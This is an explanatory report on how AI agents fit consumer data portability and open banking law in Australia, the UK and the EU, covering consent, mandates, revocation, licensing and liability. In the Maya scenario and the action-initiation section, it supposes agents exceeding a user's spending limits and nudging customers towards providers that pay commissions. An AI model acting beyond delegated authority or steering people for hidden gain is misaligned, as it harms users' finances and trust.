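# AI agents and consumer data rights: consent, limits, revocation and liability in Australia, the UK and the EU

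## What happens when an AI agent uses a person's right to share their data?

A data portability right is a person's legal right to receive data about them in usable form, or to have it sent to a third party they choose. The European Union created a general version in Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018 and which the UK kept after leaving the EU. A person can ask a company for a machine-readable copy of the personal data they gave it, and can ask the company to send that data directly to another firm where this is technically feasible. The company normally has a month to respond, which is fast enough for moving a photo library but too slow for a budgeting app that needs to show today's bank balance.

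Open banking is a set of rules and interfaces that make banks share account data with outside firms the customer has chosen, and accept payment instructions through them. The EU required it in its second Payment Services Directive, which applied from January 2018, and the UK's system grew from the same directive. Australia's Consumer Data Right (CDR) is broader, starting with banking and extending to other sectors. Policymakers call open banking "open finance" when it extends to products such as mortgages, savings and pensions, and "smart data" when it extends beyond finance.

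Take-up is much higher in the UK than in Australia. In April 2026 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reported about 17 million open banking users, nearly one adult in three, and according to FCA figures open banking payments grew 53% in 2025. Australia's scheme, which operates in banking and energy, had 1.2 million active users in May 2026, according to *Australia opens the next chapter of consumer data rights* (Harrison, 2026).

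Read access is permission to see data, while action initiation is permission to have something done, such as making a payment or switching accounts. UK and EU rules provide for both, at least for payments. The Australian scheme remains read-only. Parliament has passed a law that allows action initiation, but by May 2026 no minister had designated any action under it.

AI products have also mostly been limited to reading data. When OpenAI added personal finance tools to ChatGPT in May 2026, for Pro subscribers in the United States, the chatbot could analyse a user's balances, transactions, investments and debts but could not move money, Quartz (2026) reported. In October, large US banks let outside agents see customers' accounts but stopped them moving money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

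In the ChatGPT launch, the consumer is the person whose data is shared. The agent is ChatGPT, or more generally any software built on an AI model that takes steps towards a goal for a user. The agent's provider is OpenAI. The data holder is the firm that has the data and shares it, in this case a bank such as Chase. Plaid, a company that links apps to bank accounts, makes the connection. In Australia, the UK and the EU, a firm doing Plaid's job generally needs a licence or accreditation from a regulator, so it is the licensed third party. The agent's provider and the licensed third party can be the same company or separate companies with a contract between them.

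### An ordinary connection

Suppose Maya, who banks in the UK, installs a budgeting app. No AI agent is involved yet. To connect the app to her current account, she and the two firms go through roughly these steps:

1. The app tells Maya which data it wants, what for and for how long, and she agrees. This permission, which she gives to the third party, is her consent.
2. The third party sends the bank a request describing that access, and Maya's phone switches over to the bank's own app or website.
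3. Maya proves to the bank who she is. UK and EU rules require strong customer authentication, meaning two independent factors such as her phone and her fingerprint. Because she does this with the bank, the budgeting app never receives her password.
4. The bank shows her which firm is asking, she picks the accounts to share, and she confirms. This second permission, which she confirms with the data holder, is the authorisation.
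5. The bank sends her back to the budgeting app with a one-time code. The third party's server returns the code to the bank, proves its own identity and receives an access token in exchange. The token is a digital credential that the bank's interface accepts in place of a password.
6. From then on the third party attaches the token to each request for data. The bank checks that the token is genuine, that it has not expired and that the request falls within its scope, which is the data and actions the permission covers. Then it sends the data.

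The underlying standard is OAuth 2.0, which the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, published in 2012. Many services outside banking use it too, for example to let a printing website fetch pictures from someone's online photo album. In finance, it replaced screen scraping, in which an app asks for the customer's bank password, logs in as the customer and copies whatever is on the page. The password gives the app access to the entire account with no end date, and the customer cannot withdraw one app's access without changing the password for every app. Screen scraping is still used. Ian Oppermann of Australia's competition regulator, which polices the CDR, said in May 2026 that it "can still be easier" than complying with the scheme's rules, according to Harrison.

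The way OAuth renews access matters a great deal when AI agents are involved. An access token usually lasts only minutes, so the bank can also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the third party exchanges for new access tokens until the permission runs out. Maya is not present for these exchanges, so open banking has always let software fetch data while the customer is asleep, using an approval given weeks earlier.

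UK and Australian open banking tie each token to a security certificate belonging to the licensed firm. The bank therefore knows which firm is calling, and a thief who copies the token cannot use it elsewhere. But the basic flow doesn't show the bank whether a fixed program or an AI model triggered the request.

### An agent in the app's place

Mills (2026) argued in the Mills Review, a report to the FCA's board titled *AI and the future of retail financial services*, that the approval click in open banking cannot accommodate an agent that acts over days or weeks, even though the permission behind it is limited in time and scope and the customer can revoke it. For read access this is too strong, since refresh tokens already allow months of unattended use. A stronger argument is that an agent is less predictable. A budgeting app does the same few things every day, and Maya could find out on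 the first day what they are. With an agent she knows much less about what she is approving.

A person gives the agent a goal in ordinary language, such as "keep my bills covered and get me a decent rate on what's left". The model turns that goal into steps, and it may pick different steps next month. Mills uses the term "goal data" for the information that determines what an agent is trying to achieve and for whom, and warns that an agent with poor goal data will competently pursue the wrong objective. A connection screen can list data types, a purpose and an end date, but it has no obvious place to record what the person means by a "decent" rate.

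Time can also pass between the permission and the act. Maya might set her preferences in March and the agent might act on them in June, after her rent has gone up. According to the review, it is no longer enough to show that the customer once consented. Someone has to show that the particular action falls within a "valid, live and properly scoped delegation of authority". Delegated authority is power that a person gives to someone else, or to software, to act for them within set limits.

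The agent may also deal with several firms. Each bank runs its own version of the six steps and issues its own token, so an agent that monitors accounts at four banks works under four separate permissions, and no bank can total the agent's activity across all four. The UK has no standard framework for a person to give an agent authority over a wider set of financial actions.

Developers increasingly split a job among several specialised agents. Maya's agent might pass the rate comparison to one helper agent and the transfer to another, each run by a different company, although she approved only one connection with one firm. If the main agent lets a helper use that connection, the helper gets all the access the token allows unless the provider has added a narrower limit. Richer permission formats try to address this problem, unlike plain OAuth tokens.

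Australia's scheme faces the same difficulty. Harrison reported that Scott Farrell, who chairs the Data Standards Body and whose 2017 report laid out the CDR, told a Sydney conference in May 2026 that a "strict deterministic consent flow won't work" and would need an overlay. Farrell also wanted the scheme to still be designed for humans rather than machines, because it depends on people's trust.

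Some people skip the consent flow. Yonder Consulting surveyed 5,026 UK adults for the Mills Review, and among the roughly 900 who already used AI for personal finance, 24% said they had uploaded personal data or documents to it. A bank statement uploaded to a chatbot has no access token, and so no scope or expiry date, and the bank never learns that it was shared. Other customers give the agent their bank login, which is screen scraping with a more capable program. PYMNTS reported that by October 2026 four of the biggest US banks were turning such agents away.

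### Degrees of delegation

Using an AI agent can mean anything from asking it a question to handing over the household finances. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The paper treats the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A product can therefore let a weak model act freely in someone's bank account, or require a very capable one to ask permission for everything.

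The Mills Review adapted the five roles to retail finance. The labels describe the human, so the "consultant" is the person whom the software consults.

| Human's role | What the AI does | How this would look with Maya's savings |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on demand, for example by summarising product terms | She asks what rate she earns, then moves money herself |
| Collaborator | Plans alongside the user, for example comparing products as the user refines the search | She and the agent narrow a list of accounts together |
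| Consultant | Leads the work and asks for guidance, for example building a switching plan | She answers questions about access and risk, then decides |
| Approver | Prepares or starts an action and waits for sign-off | She says yes or no to each transfer |
| Observer | Acts continuously within boundaries set in advance and keeps a log | She reads afterwards what it moved |

A person acting as an operator, collaborator or consultant can use an agent that has only read access, while an approver or observer needs one that can initiate actions. The approver's role fits open banking as it stands, because a human still confirms each payment. The observer's role strains the system. Mills argues that its deeper risks concern consent, accountability, audit and redress, because the person sets the terms and checks results afterwards instead of making each decision. The review expects few parts of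 financial services to become entirely autonomous, and consumers to be observers only in rare cases.

Fewer people say they would use an AI when it has more freedom to act. In the Yonder survey, 36% of adults said they would definitely or probably use an AI that reviewed their accounts and made recommendations. The figure was 30% for an AI that could act but asked permission each time, and 20% for one that acted alone on preset instructions or goals. Among people who already used AI, 28% said they would use one that acted alone. The survey asked about hypothetical products, so it is weak evidence of what people would do with a real product and real money.

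An agent can also operate at several levels of autonomy at once. A sensible design might let it move small sums without asking but require approval before it opens an account, so the same person would be an observer for the first task and an approver for the second.

### Maya's agent

Maya now replaces the budgeting app with an agent. She lets it read her accounts and move spare cash to her own savings account for six months. It can move up to £200 per transfer and £500 per month, or £3,000 in total. As an observer, she can monitor the transfers but does not approve each one. Some months later, while the permission is still in force, the agent finds a savings account at another bank that pays a better rate.

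Her arrangement is a mandate, a recorded instruction that sets out what an agent may do, within what limits and until when. It raises four questions, which UK regulators are already approaching through existing law. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, October 2026), a joint statement by the UK's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators, outlines how that law applies to personal AI agents.

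Her instruction to "move spare cash to my savings" could be read narrowly, as covering only transfers into the savings account she already had. If it is read by its purpose, which was to earn more on her spare money, it could also cover the new account, since that would be hers too. But opening the account means accepting a contract, passing an identity check and sharing her data with a firm she has never dealt with, and her instruction mentions none of these.

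A computer can easily check Maya's limits of £200 per transfer and £500 a month, but enforcement depends on where those limits are recorded. If her bank holds them, it can refuse a transfer of £201. If they exist only in her instructions to the agent, they work only if the agent follows them. The month might be a calendar month or any thirty days, and two helper agents that each keep their own tally could move £1,000 between them. Checking whether money is "spare" is harder, because it requires a judgement about bills that have not arrived.

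Panellists at a US banking conference in November 2026 discussed how a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). The FCA now expects firms to prepare for customers who come to them through agents. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reported that a firm should be able to tell when it is dealing with an agent, and should know what the customer has consented to and the limits of the agent's permission.

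To stop the agent, she could type "stop" to it, disconnect it in the third party's app, or end the access at her bank. Each of these acts on a different part of the data-sharing arrangement. Cancelling the token at her old bank does not end a connection the agent has since made at the new one, or recall data that a helper agent has already copied.

If the agent makes a mistake, the loss could fall on Maya, the agent's provider, the licensed third party or one of the banks. The agent might break her limits by sending £2,000 to the new bank in one go, or stay within them but move £200 the day before her rent is due and tip her into an overdraft. Mills predicts that a regulated firm unable to settle who is liable for a third-party agent's mistakes will ask the customer to confirm every step. That would turn Maya from an observer back into an approver, whatever her mandate allowed. The restrictions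 at the big US banks are consistent with this prediction, though a fear of fraud would also explain them. One participant in the FCA's focus groups, imagining an agent's mistake, wondered, "It cost me loads of money, am I protected". In the Yonder survey, only around two in five people could correctly say what protection they have when they take financial advice from a general-purpose AI tool.

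## Who may collect data for a consumer, and can an AI agent be one of them?

An AI agent cannot hold the right to collect a consumer's data, because the laws in Australia, the UK and the EU give that right only to people and organisations. A company that runs an agent can hold it. When Maya's agent reads her current account, her legal position depends on which company provides the service to her and whether a regulator has given that company permission to do so.

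This is simple when one company runs the agent and has the licence. It is harder with general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, whose makers have so far relied on a separate firm to connect to the banks. The three regimes differ in how far a licensed firm may pass data to these makers.

### Australia's accredited firms and their partners

Parliament created the Consumer Data Right (CDR) in 2019 by adding Part IVD to the Competition and Consumer Act 2010. A minister first designates a sector of the economy under section 56AC. According to an explanatory statement from the Australian Government (2024), the designation also specifies which data the scheme covers and which classes of firm hold it. The CDR Rules, which date from 2020, set out how the scheme works in detail.

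An app or agent normally gets access to consumer data through accreditation. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) accredits firms that are fit to manage the data, meet a set security standard, have adequate insurance and belong to an external scheme that hears consumers' complaints. Foreign companies can apply. An accredited firm may request data from a bank, and the March 2025 version of the Rules then requires the bank to ask the consumer to authorise the disclosure (Australian Government, 2025).

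An accredited firm has a claim to accurate data as well as to access. According to Bright Law's *Consumer Data Right (CDR) update*, National Australia Bank paid A$751,200 in penalties after the ACCC alleged that it had left out credit limits or given inaccurate ones in response to four requests from accredited providers. Some of those providers offered tools for mortgage brokers, who need accurate limits. A firm that copies a credit limit from a web page has no such claim if the page is wrong.

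A company without accreditation can take part in several ways, including as a CDR representative, which deals with consumers under a contract with an accredited firm, its principal. The principal collects the data from the bank, passes it to the representative, and is responsible for what the representative does with it. In explanatory material on draft changes to the Rules, the Australian Treasury (2024) explained that the principal must make sure its representatives follow the scheme's data standards as if they were accredited. This is the most natural option for a start-up that has built an agent and doesn't want to go through accreditation.

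An outsourced service provider works for an accredited firm. If an accredited budgeting company sent its customers' transactions to an AI company's servers for analysis, the AI company would normally be an outsourced service provider. It would have no relationship of its own with the customers and could use their data only to serve the budgeting company.

A consumer can also tell an accredited firm to send data to a trusted adviser. The Rules list the eligible professions, including accountants, lawyers, tax agents, financial advisers and mortgage brokers. The adviser needs no accreditation, and the scheme's privacy safeguards stop applying once the data arrives, on the assumption that the adviser's professional duties will protect it. An AI assistant cannot be a trusted adviser, but an accountant who receives the data can put it into an AI tool. Only the accountant's professional duties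 and general privacy law then govern what happens to it.

Businesses can share their data more freely than individuals can. Since 2023, a business consumer has been able to have an accredited firm disclose the business's data to any person the business names, provided the purpose is to supply goods or services to the business. For example, a café owner could lawfully have the café's transaction data sent to an unaccredited AI company, but could not do the same with data from a personal account.

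An AI agent cannot be a nominated representative, who gives and manages authorisations at the bank for a consumer that is not an individual, such as a company. The draft amendments of the Australian Treasury (2024) describe nominated representatives as individuals aged 18 or over. The amendments would have made it easier to appoint them online, but would still have limited the role to people.

In October 2025 Treasury was consulting on a broader change, a new "third-party consent model", and on a separate exemption that would let 55 banks and credit unions opt out of the scheme, according to FinTech Australia's *Policy Update* (2025). FinTech Australia, which represents financial technology firms, was worried about the exemption because much of the scheme's value comes from covering all of a consumer's accounts. It is uncertain whether the government has since adopted either proposal. An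 agent's provider can rely on the new model only once it is in the Rules.

Bright Law's *CDR Rules for non-bank lenders* reports that the government has registered rules extending the scheme to non-bank lenders. According to Jacobson's *Consumer Data Right Draft Rules for non-bank lending*, the earlier draft scheduled consumer data sharing to start with the largest lenders in November 2026 and be fully phased in by September 2027. The draft also limited sharing to the most recent two years of transactions, so an agent comparing loans would have only that history to work with.

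This serves a fairly small group so far. Harrison reported 1.2 million active users in May 2026, which would be only about one Australian adult in eighteen even if each user were a different person.

### The UK's two kinds of provider

The UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017 define two services. An account information service is an online service that gives a customer consolidated information about payment accounts at other firms, such as a single screen with balances from four banks. A payment initiation service starts a payment from an account at another firm when the customer asks. A firm that offers only account information can register with the FCA under a lighter process, while one that initiates payments needs a full licence, which includes capital requirements. Both need insurance.

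Under regulations 69 and 70, a bank must give these firms access when the customer consents, and it cannot require them to sign a contract first. Access is effectively free. A bank can refuse a licensed firm only if it has evidence of unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it must report the refusal to the FCA. In the United States, JPMorgan Chase will not allow outside AI agents to move money or pay bills from customers' accounts, according to PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026). A UK bank could not apply such a blanket ban to a licensed payment firm just because the firm used an AI agent.

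The rules also bar an account information provider from using, accessing or storing the data for any purpose except the service the customer explicitly requested. This is stricter than general data protection law, which sometimes lets a company use data for a new purpose on another legal ground.

The government is now reconsidering parts of this arrangement. The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published in July, asked whether the definitions of the two services are still fit for purpose and acknowledged that the regulations predate modern AI. It also described concerns that large companies could use the free interfaces at significant scale. One idea is to let banks require a contract and a fee above some high volume of requests. The consultation discusses large companies in general, but a popular assistant that checked millions of accounts several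 times a day would be an obvious candidate. Requiring contracts would reduce the independence from banks that the 2017 regulations gave these heavy users.

The legal basis for open banking is also changing. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives ministers powers to create smart data schemes in any sector. Regulations under the Act can require a data holder to give a customer's data to the customer or to an "authorised person", meaning someone who fits a description in the regulations and whom the customer has authorised to receive the data. The term is confusing because in older UK financial law it means a firm with the regulator's permission.

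The Act therefore doesn't settle whether an AI company can be an authorised person. A scheme for energy data might admit any company that passes a security check, while one for pensions might require a full FCA licence. For open banking, the government committed to lay the regulations by the end of 2026 and to let the FCA write the detailed rules. It intends to keep the existing rights of access in statute, so access to bank accounts should still go through registered and licensed payment firms.

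### The EU's payment rules and the law that will replace them

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) created the same two services, which the UK regulations copied. A firm licensed in one member state can offer its services in the others. The directive has no separate rules for AI agents. *Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing by the international law firm Osborne Clarke, identifies the main open question as who provides the payment service in a given arrangement. The chain might include an AI company, a connecting firm, a payment processor and two banks, and whichever of them provides the service needs the licence.

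Two new laws will replace PSD2. A new directive, PSD3, will mainly cover licensing, supervision and financial soundness. A Payment Services Regulation (PSR) will cover users' rights, strong authentication and open banking, according to Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). A regulation applies directly across the EU, so providers will no longer face 27 national versions of the open banking rules.

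Neither text is law yet. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached agreement in November 2025. The Council adopted its position on both texts on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). As of 2 November, Parliament still had to vote at second reading, and the texts then had to be signed and published. The chair of the responsible committee had said she would recommend accepting the text without changes, so its content is probably settled. PSD2 still applies in the meantime.

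### Europe's abandoned plan for other financial data

PSD2 covers only payment accounts, so it gives Maya's counterpart in Munich no right to have an agent read her investments, insurance policies or pension. In June 2023 the European Commission proposed to fix this with a Financial Data Access Regulation (FIDA). It would have required financial firms to share such data through standard interfaces at the customer's request, and would have allowed a new type of licensed company, the financial information service provider, to collect it.

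Reports from earlier in 2026 describe the talks as stalled or about to restart, and both descriptions were fair at the time. Negotiations between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission had stopped in June 2025. In April 2026 the Commission circulated an unofficial paper, *Options for finalising trilogue negotiations* (2026), to try to finish them. A month later the consultancy Projective Group saw signs of movement in *FiDA back in motion* (2026), but also noted growing calls for deregulation, with Germany playing a key role.

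On 4 November 2026 the European Commission announced in its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026) that it would withdraw proposals that had failed to win enough support from Parliament and the Council. FIDA is one of them. According to Domain Brief's *Die EU-Kommission will den Entwurf zum Zugang zu Finanzdaten zurückziehen*, the Commission saw no prospect of a majority in the Council and plans to complete the withdrawal within six months.

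Banks and insurers mostly welcomed the news that the EU wants to drop FIDA, as IT Finanzmagazin's *EU will bei FIDA den Stecker ziehen* (2026) reports. Jörg Asmussen of the German insurers' association called FIDA an expensive data highway that no customer had asked for. Germany's cooperative banks argued that it would have opened European financial data to big technology companies from outside Europe, and they prefer interfaces that banks offer under contract. Fintech companies feared that data would stay locked up in the firms that already have it.

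*AI's Back Door to Finance* (Nolan, 2026) applies the fintechs' argument to AI. Suppose a small European company and a global platform both offer an assistant that looks for better financial products. Without a legal right to the data, each needs commercial deals with banks and insurers, and the platform will get them much more easily because it has hundreds of millions of users. Nolan also cites a Commission estimate, which predates AI agents, that opening up the data would bring €4.6 billion to €12.4 billion a year in economic benefits.

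The cooperative banks and Nolan are worried about the same companies, but Nolan's argument is stronger. Contract-based access favours companies with bargaining power, which the platforms have. If big technology companies were the real concern, lawmakers could have excluded them by name and kept the right for everyone else, as the EU has already done with data from connected devices. The banks' separate objection to the cost of building the interfaces is more convincing, especially if few customers would have used them.

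### Rights that don't need a financial licence

The EU has other data portability rights, and an AI company can receive data under them without becoming a financial firm. Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers data that the person provided, where a firm processes it by automated means on the basis of consent or a contract. European data protection authorities count data that the firm observed, such as a transaction history, as provided by the person, but not conclusions the firm drew, such as a credit score. Firms have a month to respond, so this right suits Maya only for getting a one-off copy of the data.

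The Digital Markets Act is faster but narrower. Article 6(9) applies to "gatekeepers", the very large platforms that the Commission has designated, including Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. A gatekeeper must give users, and third parties they authorise, free and continuous access to the data that users provide or generate on its main platform services. An agent's provider could be one of those third parties and could then see, for example, what Maya's Munich counterpart has searched for or bought on a marketplace. That data might help the provider guess her spending plans, but it wouldn't show her bank balance.

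The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers data from connected products such as cars and heat pumps. Under Article 5, a user "or a party acting on behalf of a user" can tell the data holder to share the data with a third party. Of all the laws here, this one comes closest to providing for an AI agent, since a company could use its software to make requests for a user, though the company would still be the party acting.

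Article 5 also bars gatekeepers from receiving the data as third parties, and from soliciting or paying users to hand over data the users have already obtained. A start-up's home-energy agent could collect readings from a heat pump under this right, but Google's could not. The position is less certain for a start-up that builds its agent on a gatekeeper's AI model. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, bar a third party from subcontracting its service to a gatekeeper but allow it to use the gatekeeper's data processing services. Renting servers is clearly fine, but a model that reads the data, decides what to do and writes the answer performs a good part of the service, so using one may count as subcontracting.

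### Where an AI agent fits

For bank data, the practical possibilities come down to who has the licence and how the data reaches the model.

| Arrangement | Who has the licence | What binds the AI provider | Where protection weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent run by a licensed firm | The AI provider itself | Financial rules and data protection law | Accounts and advice that the licence doesn't cover |
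| General assistant connected through a licensed firm | The connecting firm, and in some cases the AI provider too | Data protection law, its contract with the connecting firm, and financial rules if it needs a licence | When data passes from the connecting firm to the assistant |
| Assistant given uploaded statements | Nobody | Data protection law and its own terms | At the upload |
| Assistant given a bank password | Nobody, although UK and EU law may require a licence | Data protection law and its own terms | At the login, which may also put the customer in breach of bank terms |

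### An agent run by a licensed firm

If a UK budgeting company that is already registered for account information adds an AI agent to its app, its legal duties stay much the same. It must still get the customer's consent, identify itself to the bank, keep the data secure and use it only for the requested service. Customers can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which resolves disputes between consumers and financial firms for free. An accredited Australian firm that adds an agent has equivalent duties, and its customers can complain to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority.

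If the company rents its AI model from someone else, that doesn't change who is responsible to Maya, provided that the model's owner only processes data on the company's behalf. The difficulty is that the company's permission covers only a particular service. Registration to show Maya her accounts does not allow the company to advise her on investments, which needs a separate permission in all three jurisdictions. A fixed budgeting app stays within that limit because it has no advice feature. But Maya can ask an agent that answers open questions whether to cash in her pension, and the company has to make sure the agent handles that question properly.

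The licence also doesn't widen the range of data a firm has a right to access. A licensed EU firm can get its customer's current account data under PSD2, but for data on a life insurance policy it needs the insurer's cooperation or the customer's own documents.

### A general assistant connected through a licensed firm

General assistants have mostly taken this route. Anthropic added personal finance tools to Claude in the autumn of 2026, about six months after OpenAI did so for ChatGPT. *Claude Adds Bank Account Connections for Personal Finance* (Levytam, 2026) reports that the tools connect accounts through Plaid and can analyse spending and upcoming bills, but cannot move or invest money. According to Nolan, these products and a similar one from Google had not launched in Europe by late November, but Perplexity, another US AI company, had begun offering financial analysis in 17 European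 countries in partnership with Plaid.

The data takes a longer path than it does with a budgeting app. When Maya asks the assistant about her spending, it opens a window run by the connecting firm. She approves the connection with her bank in the usual way, but the connecting firm receives the access token. That firm fetches her transactions and sends them to the assistant's servers, where the model uses them to write an answer. Only the connecting firm deals with the bank, so the bank's screen may show that firm's name instead of the assistant's.

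The assistant's provider may also need a licence. The FCA's guidance on which businesses need its permission allows for several businesses being involved in obtaining and processing account information. The one that must register is the business that gives the customer the consolidated information they asked it for. On a natural reading, that is the assistant's provider, because Maya asked the assistant for the overview and the assistant gave it to her.

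There is a respectable argument that the AI company doesn't need a registration. The connecting firm could show Maya her accounts in its own window and then, on her instructions, send a copy to the assistant. The AI company would then be more like a mortgage lender that receives a customer's transaction history from a licensed provider, and lenders don't need a registration for that. The argument is strongest when the connecting firm provides a real service to Maya, and much weaker if its window appears for thirty seconds and she never sees it again.

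UK and EU law offers a way around the problem. A licensed payment firm can register another company to provide services on its behalf, and is then responsible for that company's conduct in doing so. The law calls such a company an "agent", meaning a person who acts for another, not a software agent. An AI company could take this role, much as an Australian start-up might become a CDR representative. The regulator would then know who the company was and which licensed firm was responsible for it.

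Australia's rules are clearer. An accredited firm cannot forward an individual's bank data to an unaccredited assistant on the individual's consent alone. The assistant's provider would have to be accredited, become a CDR representative, or work behind the scenes as an outsourced provider. The main exceptions are short insights, such as confirmation of an account balance, and the wider permission for business consumers. These rules protect consumers better because the scheme's safeguards still apply after the data reaches the assistant. They also help explain why a general assistant would find Australia an awkward market to enter.

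If the AI company has no licence and is nobody's registered representative, the financial regulator cannot enforce against it the strict limit on using Maya's data for other purposes. Data protection law still applies to the company, but beyond that she depends on its promises. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Claude Personal Finance Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026), Anthropic emphasised at launch that Claude would have no advertising and that it would not train models on financial conversations. These are good promises, and a company that broke them could face action for misleading its customers. But a company can change its policy for future users, and a competitor need not make the same promises.

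In the United States, Plaid and Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents for businesses, also let an agent ask for access to a customer's bank account in the middle of a conversation, according to PYMNTS's *Plaid Gives Sierra’s AI Agents Live Access to Bank Accounts* (2026). Someone discussing a refinancing can then share account data without starting again elsewhere, but the agent asking for the data has also just been explaining why it would help. In the UK and the EU, the customer would still have to go through the bank's own login, which interrupts the conversation, though the bank does not know what the agent told her beforehand.

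### Uploaded statements and bank passwords

Uploading a bank statement avoids the licensing system. Maya downloads a PDF statement, which she is entitled to have, and gives it to a chatbot. No firm has asked her bank for anything, so nobody has provided an account information service in the ordinary sense. The AI company must still comply with data protection law in the UK and the EU, or with the Privacy Act in Australia if that Act covers it.

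By uploading a statement instead of using an open banking connection, Maya loses the limit on what her data may be used for and a list of active connections that she can review. She may also lose access to the financial complaints service, which generally deals with regulated firms. But an upload is safer than a token in that the chatbot gets only the March statement and cannot use it to make a payment. For a single question about last month's spending, an upload may expose less data than a connection that stays open for months.

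A bank password is riskier, since it opens the whole account. Under UK and EU law, whether a company needs a licence depends on the service it provides rather than the technology it uses. A company that logs in with customers' passwords and shows them their accounts in one place is offering an account information service, even if it never uses the bank's official interface. Licensed firms must also identify themselves to the bank when they connect, so they cannot log in as if they were the customer.

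AI agents complicate this because some run in the customer's own browser. If Maya logs in herself and then asks an agent to read the page, the agent's maker can plausibly say that it has sold her a tool, like a password manager or a screen reader. A service that stores her password on its own servers and logs in at night looks much more like the companies that PSD2 was written for. Agents that run in a browser hosted by the AI company but act only while the customer is watching fall between the two. Regulators will probably have to decide these cases based on who controls the session and who keeps the credentials.

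Australia hasn't banned screen scraping. A government-commissioned review of the CDR recommended a ban in 2022 where the scheme offers a workable alternative, and Treasury consulted on the practice the following year. The CDR's safeguards apply to data that firms collect through the scheme. The same bank balance can therefore be subject to strict limits on use if an accredited firm requested it through the CDR, but only to general privacy law if another firm scraped it.

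Customers who share a password may also weaken their own position in a dispute. UK and EU law requires them to take reasonable steps to keep their security details safe, and Australia's ePayments Code contains similar duties. How much of a loss they would bear depends on the facts. The bank can block an unidentified agent without breaching anyone's right of access, because the agent's maker has no such right. Nolan accepts that US banks have legitimate concerns about agents, but objects to letting them decide who can see a customer's data when the customer has agreed to share it. In the UK and the EU, a licence gives an AI company a way to overcome a bank's refusal, but only for payment accounts.

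Gaps in coverage make the unprotected routes more attractive. If a small Australian credit union opted out of the CDR, its members could not use an accredited agent with that account and would have to upload statements or hand over a password to get the same help. Without FIDA, a European would face the same choice if they wanted an agent to look at a pension whose provider has no deal with the agent's company.

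## Can an agent act on an account, or only read it?

An agent's provider can use open banking to move Maya's money in the UK. In the EU it can start payments, but she will usually have to approve each one. Australia's CDR is still read-only. None of the three regimes yet gives the provider a right to open or close an account for a customer.

Australia is the odd case, because its Parliament has passed the widest law on actions and its government has never used it.

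### Australia's unused law

Australia's Parliament passed the Treasury Laws Amendment (Consumer Data Right) Act 2024 in August 2024. The Act makes action initiation possible, but a minister must first declare a type of action and name the classes of data holder that have to carry it out. Before the declaration, the minister's department must consult, and the competition and privacy regulators must analyse the proposal. The examples in the Treasury's *Consumer Data Right* consultation on the draft law included making a payment, opening or closing an account, switching providers and updating an address with several firms at once.

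An accredited action initiator sends instructions on the consumer's behalf, and an action service provider, usually a bank or an energy company, carries them out. The initiator's accreditation must cover the type of action, so a firm accredited to switch energy plans could not start making payments, for example. Firms in a declared class must act as service providers, and others can apply to join. As with data sharing, an agent's provider could become an initiator, but the agent itself could not.

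Suppose the minister declared account closure, and a customer told her agent to close a savings account. The agent's provider would receive her request and send an instruction to her bank, which would process it. These steps fall within what the Act calls the instruction layer, and the CDR Rules could govern each of them, including what her request must contain and when it lapses. The bank would then close the account, which is the action layer. The Rules cannot dictate how the bank does this, so ordinary banking law and the bank's usual procedures apply.

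The initiator must act efficiently, honestly and fairly, both when it gives an instruction and when it suggests that a consumer give one. The duty on suggestions matters for AI agents because they can be persuasive. If an agent nudged customers towards whichever energy company paid its provider a commission, the provider could be in breach before anyone had switched. The Act does not impose the stronger duty to act in the consumer's best interests. An initiator also breaks the law if it sends an instruction that the consumer never validly requested.

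The action service provider must follow a valid instruction if it ordinarily performs actions of that type. A bank that doesn't offer joint accounts would not have to open one because an agent asked. The provider can charge no more than its normal fee for the action, so a bank that closes accounts free in a branch would have to close them free when an agent's provider asks. It can charge for processing the instruction only if the Rules allow it. The Rules may also let consumers demand reports from the bank and the agent's provider on what was requested and how the bank handled it, which would help someone who lets an agent act and checks afterwards.

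In May 2026 Harrison reported that the minister had designated no actions, and that the scheme still had no regulations or technical standards for them. No designation appears to have followed. In September the government launched the Australian Treasury's *Financial Innovation Strategy* (2026), in which it promised more work on the CDR. The measures reported in Bacudo's *Australia unveils Financial Innovation Strategy for fintech* (2026) don't include action initiation. They do include options for sharing tax records, which would add to the data that can be read. In November mortgage brokers were still lobbying for access to those records, according to Tchetchenian's *MFAA presses Treasury to bring ATO data into CDR* (2026).

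The Data Standards Body's *Generic Action Initiation* sketches how actions might work technically. It is an experimental draft, version 0.0.1, offered as a "strawman" for comment when obligations were expected to begin by 2025. In this draft, the permission that the customer confirms with the bank limits which instructions the initiator can send, but is not itself an instruction. The initiator can ask the bank to check an instruction, hold it ready or carry it out, and the bank can ask for further proof of identity. An agent could therefore prepare an account closure and leave the customer to submit it.

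### Richards's objection

Heidi Richards argued in *CDR Action Initiation and the Complexity Curse* (2026) that the split between instruction and action cannot work for most financial products. The split comes from software engineering, where a programmer can rewrite one layer of a system without disturbing the others. Financial regulation isn't divided into layers like this. It applies to a firm's dealings with customers from the first conversation onwards, and many of those dealings fall in the instruction layer.

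An Australian firm needs a financial services licence to arrange for someone to acquire or give up a financial product, and a bank account is a financial product. So even an initiator that only passed on a request to open an account would probably need a licence from the financial services regulator, on top of its CDR accreditation from the competition regulator. If it helped with loan applications, it would probably need a credit licence too, and might owe the customer the same best-interests duty as a mortgage broker.

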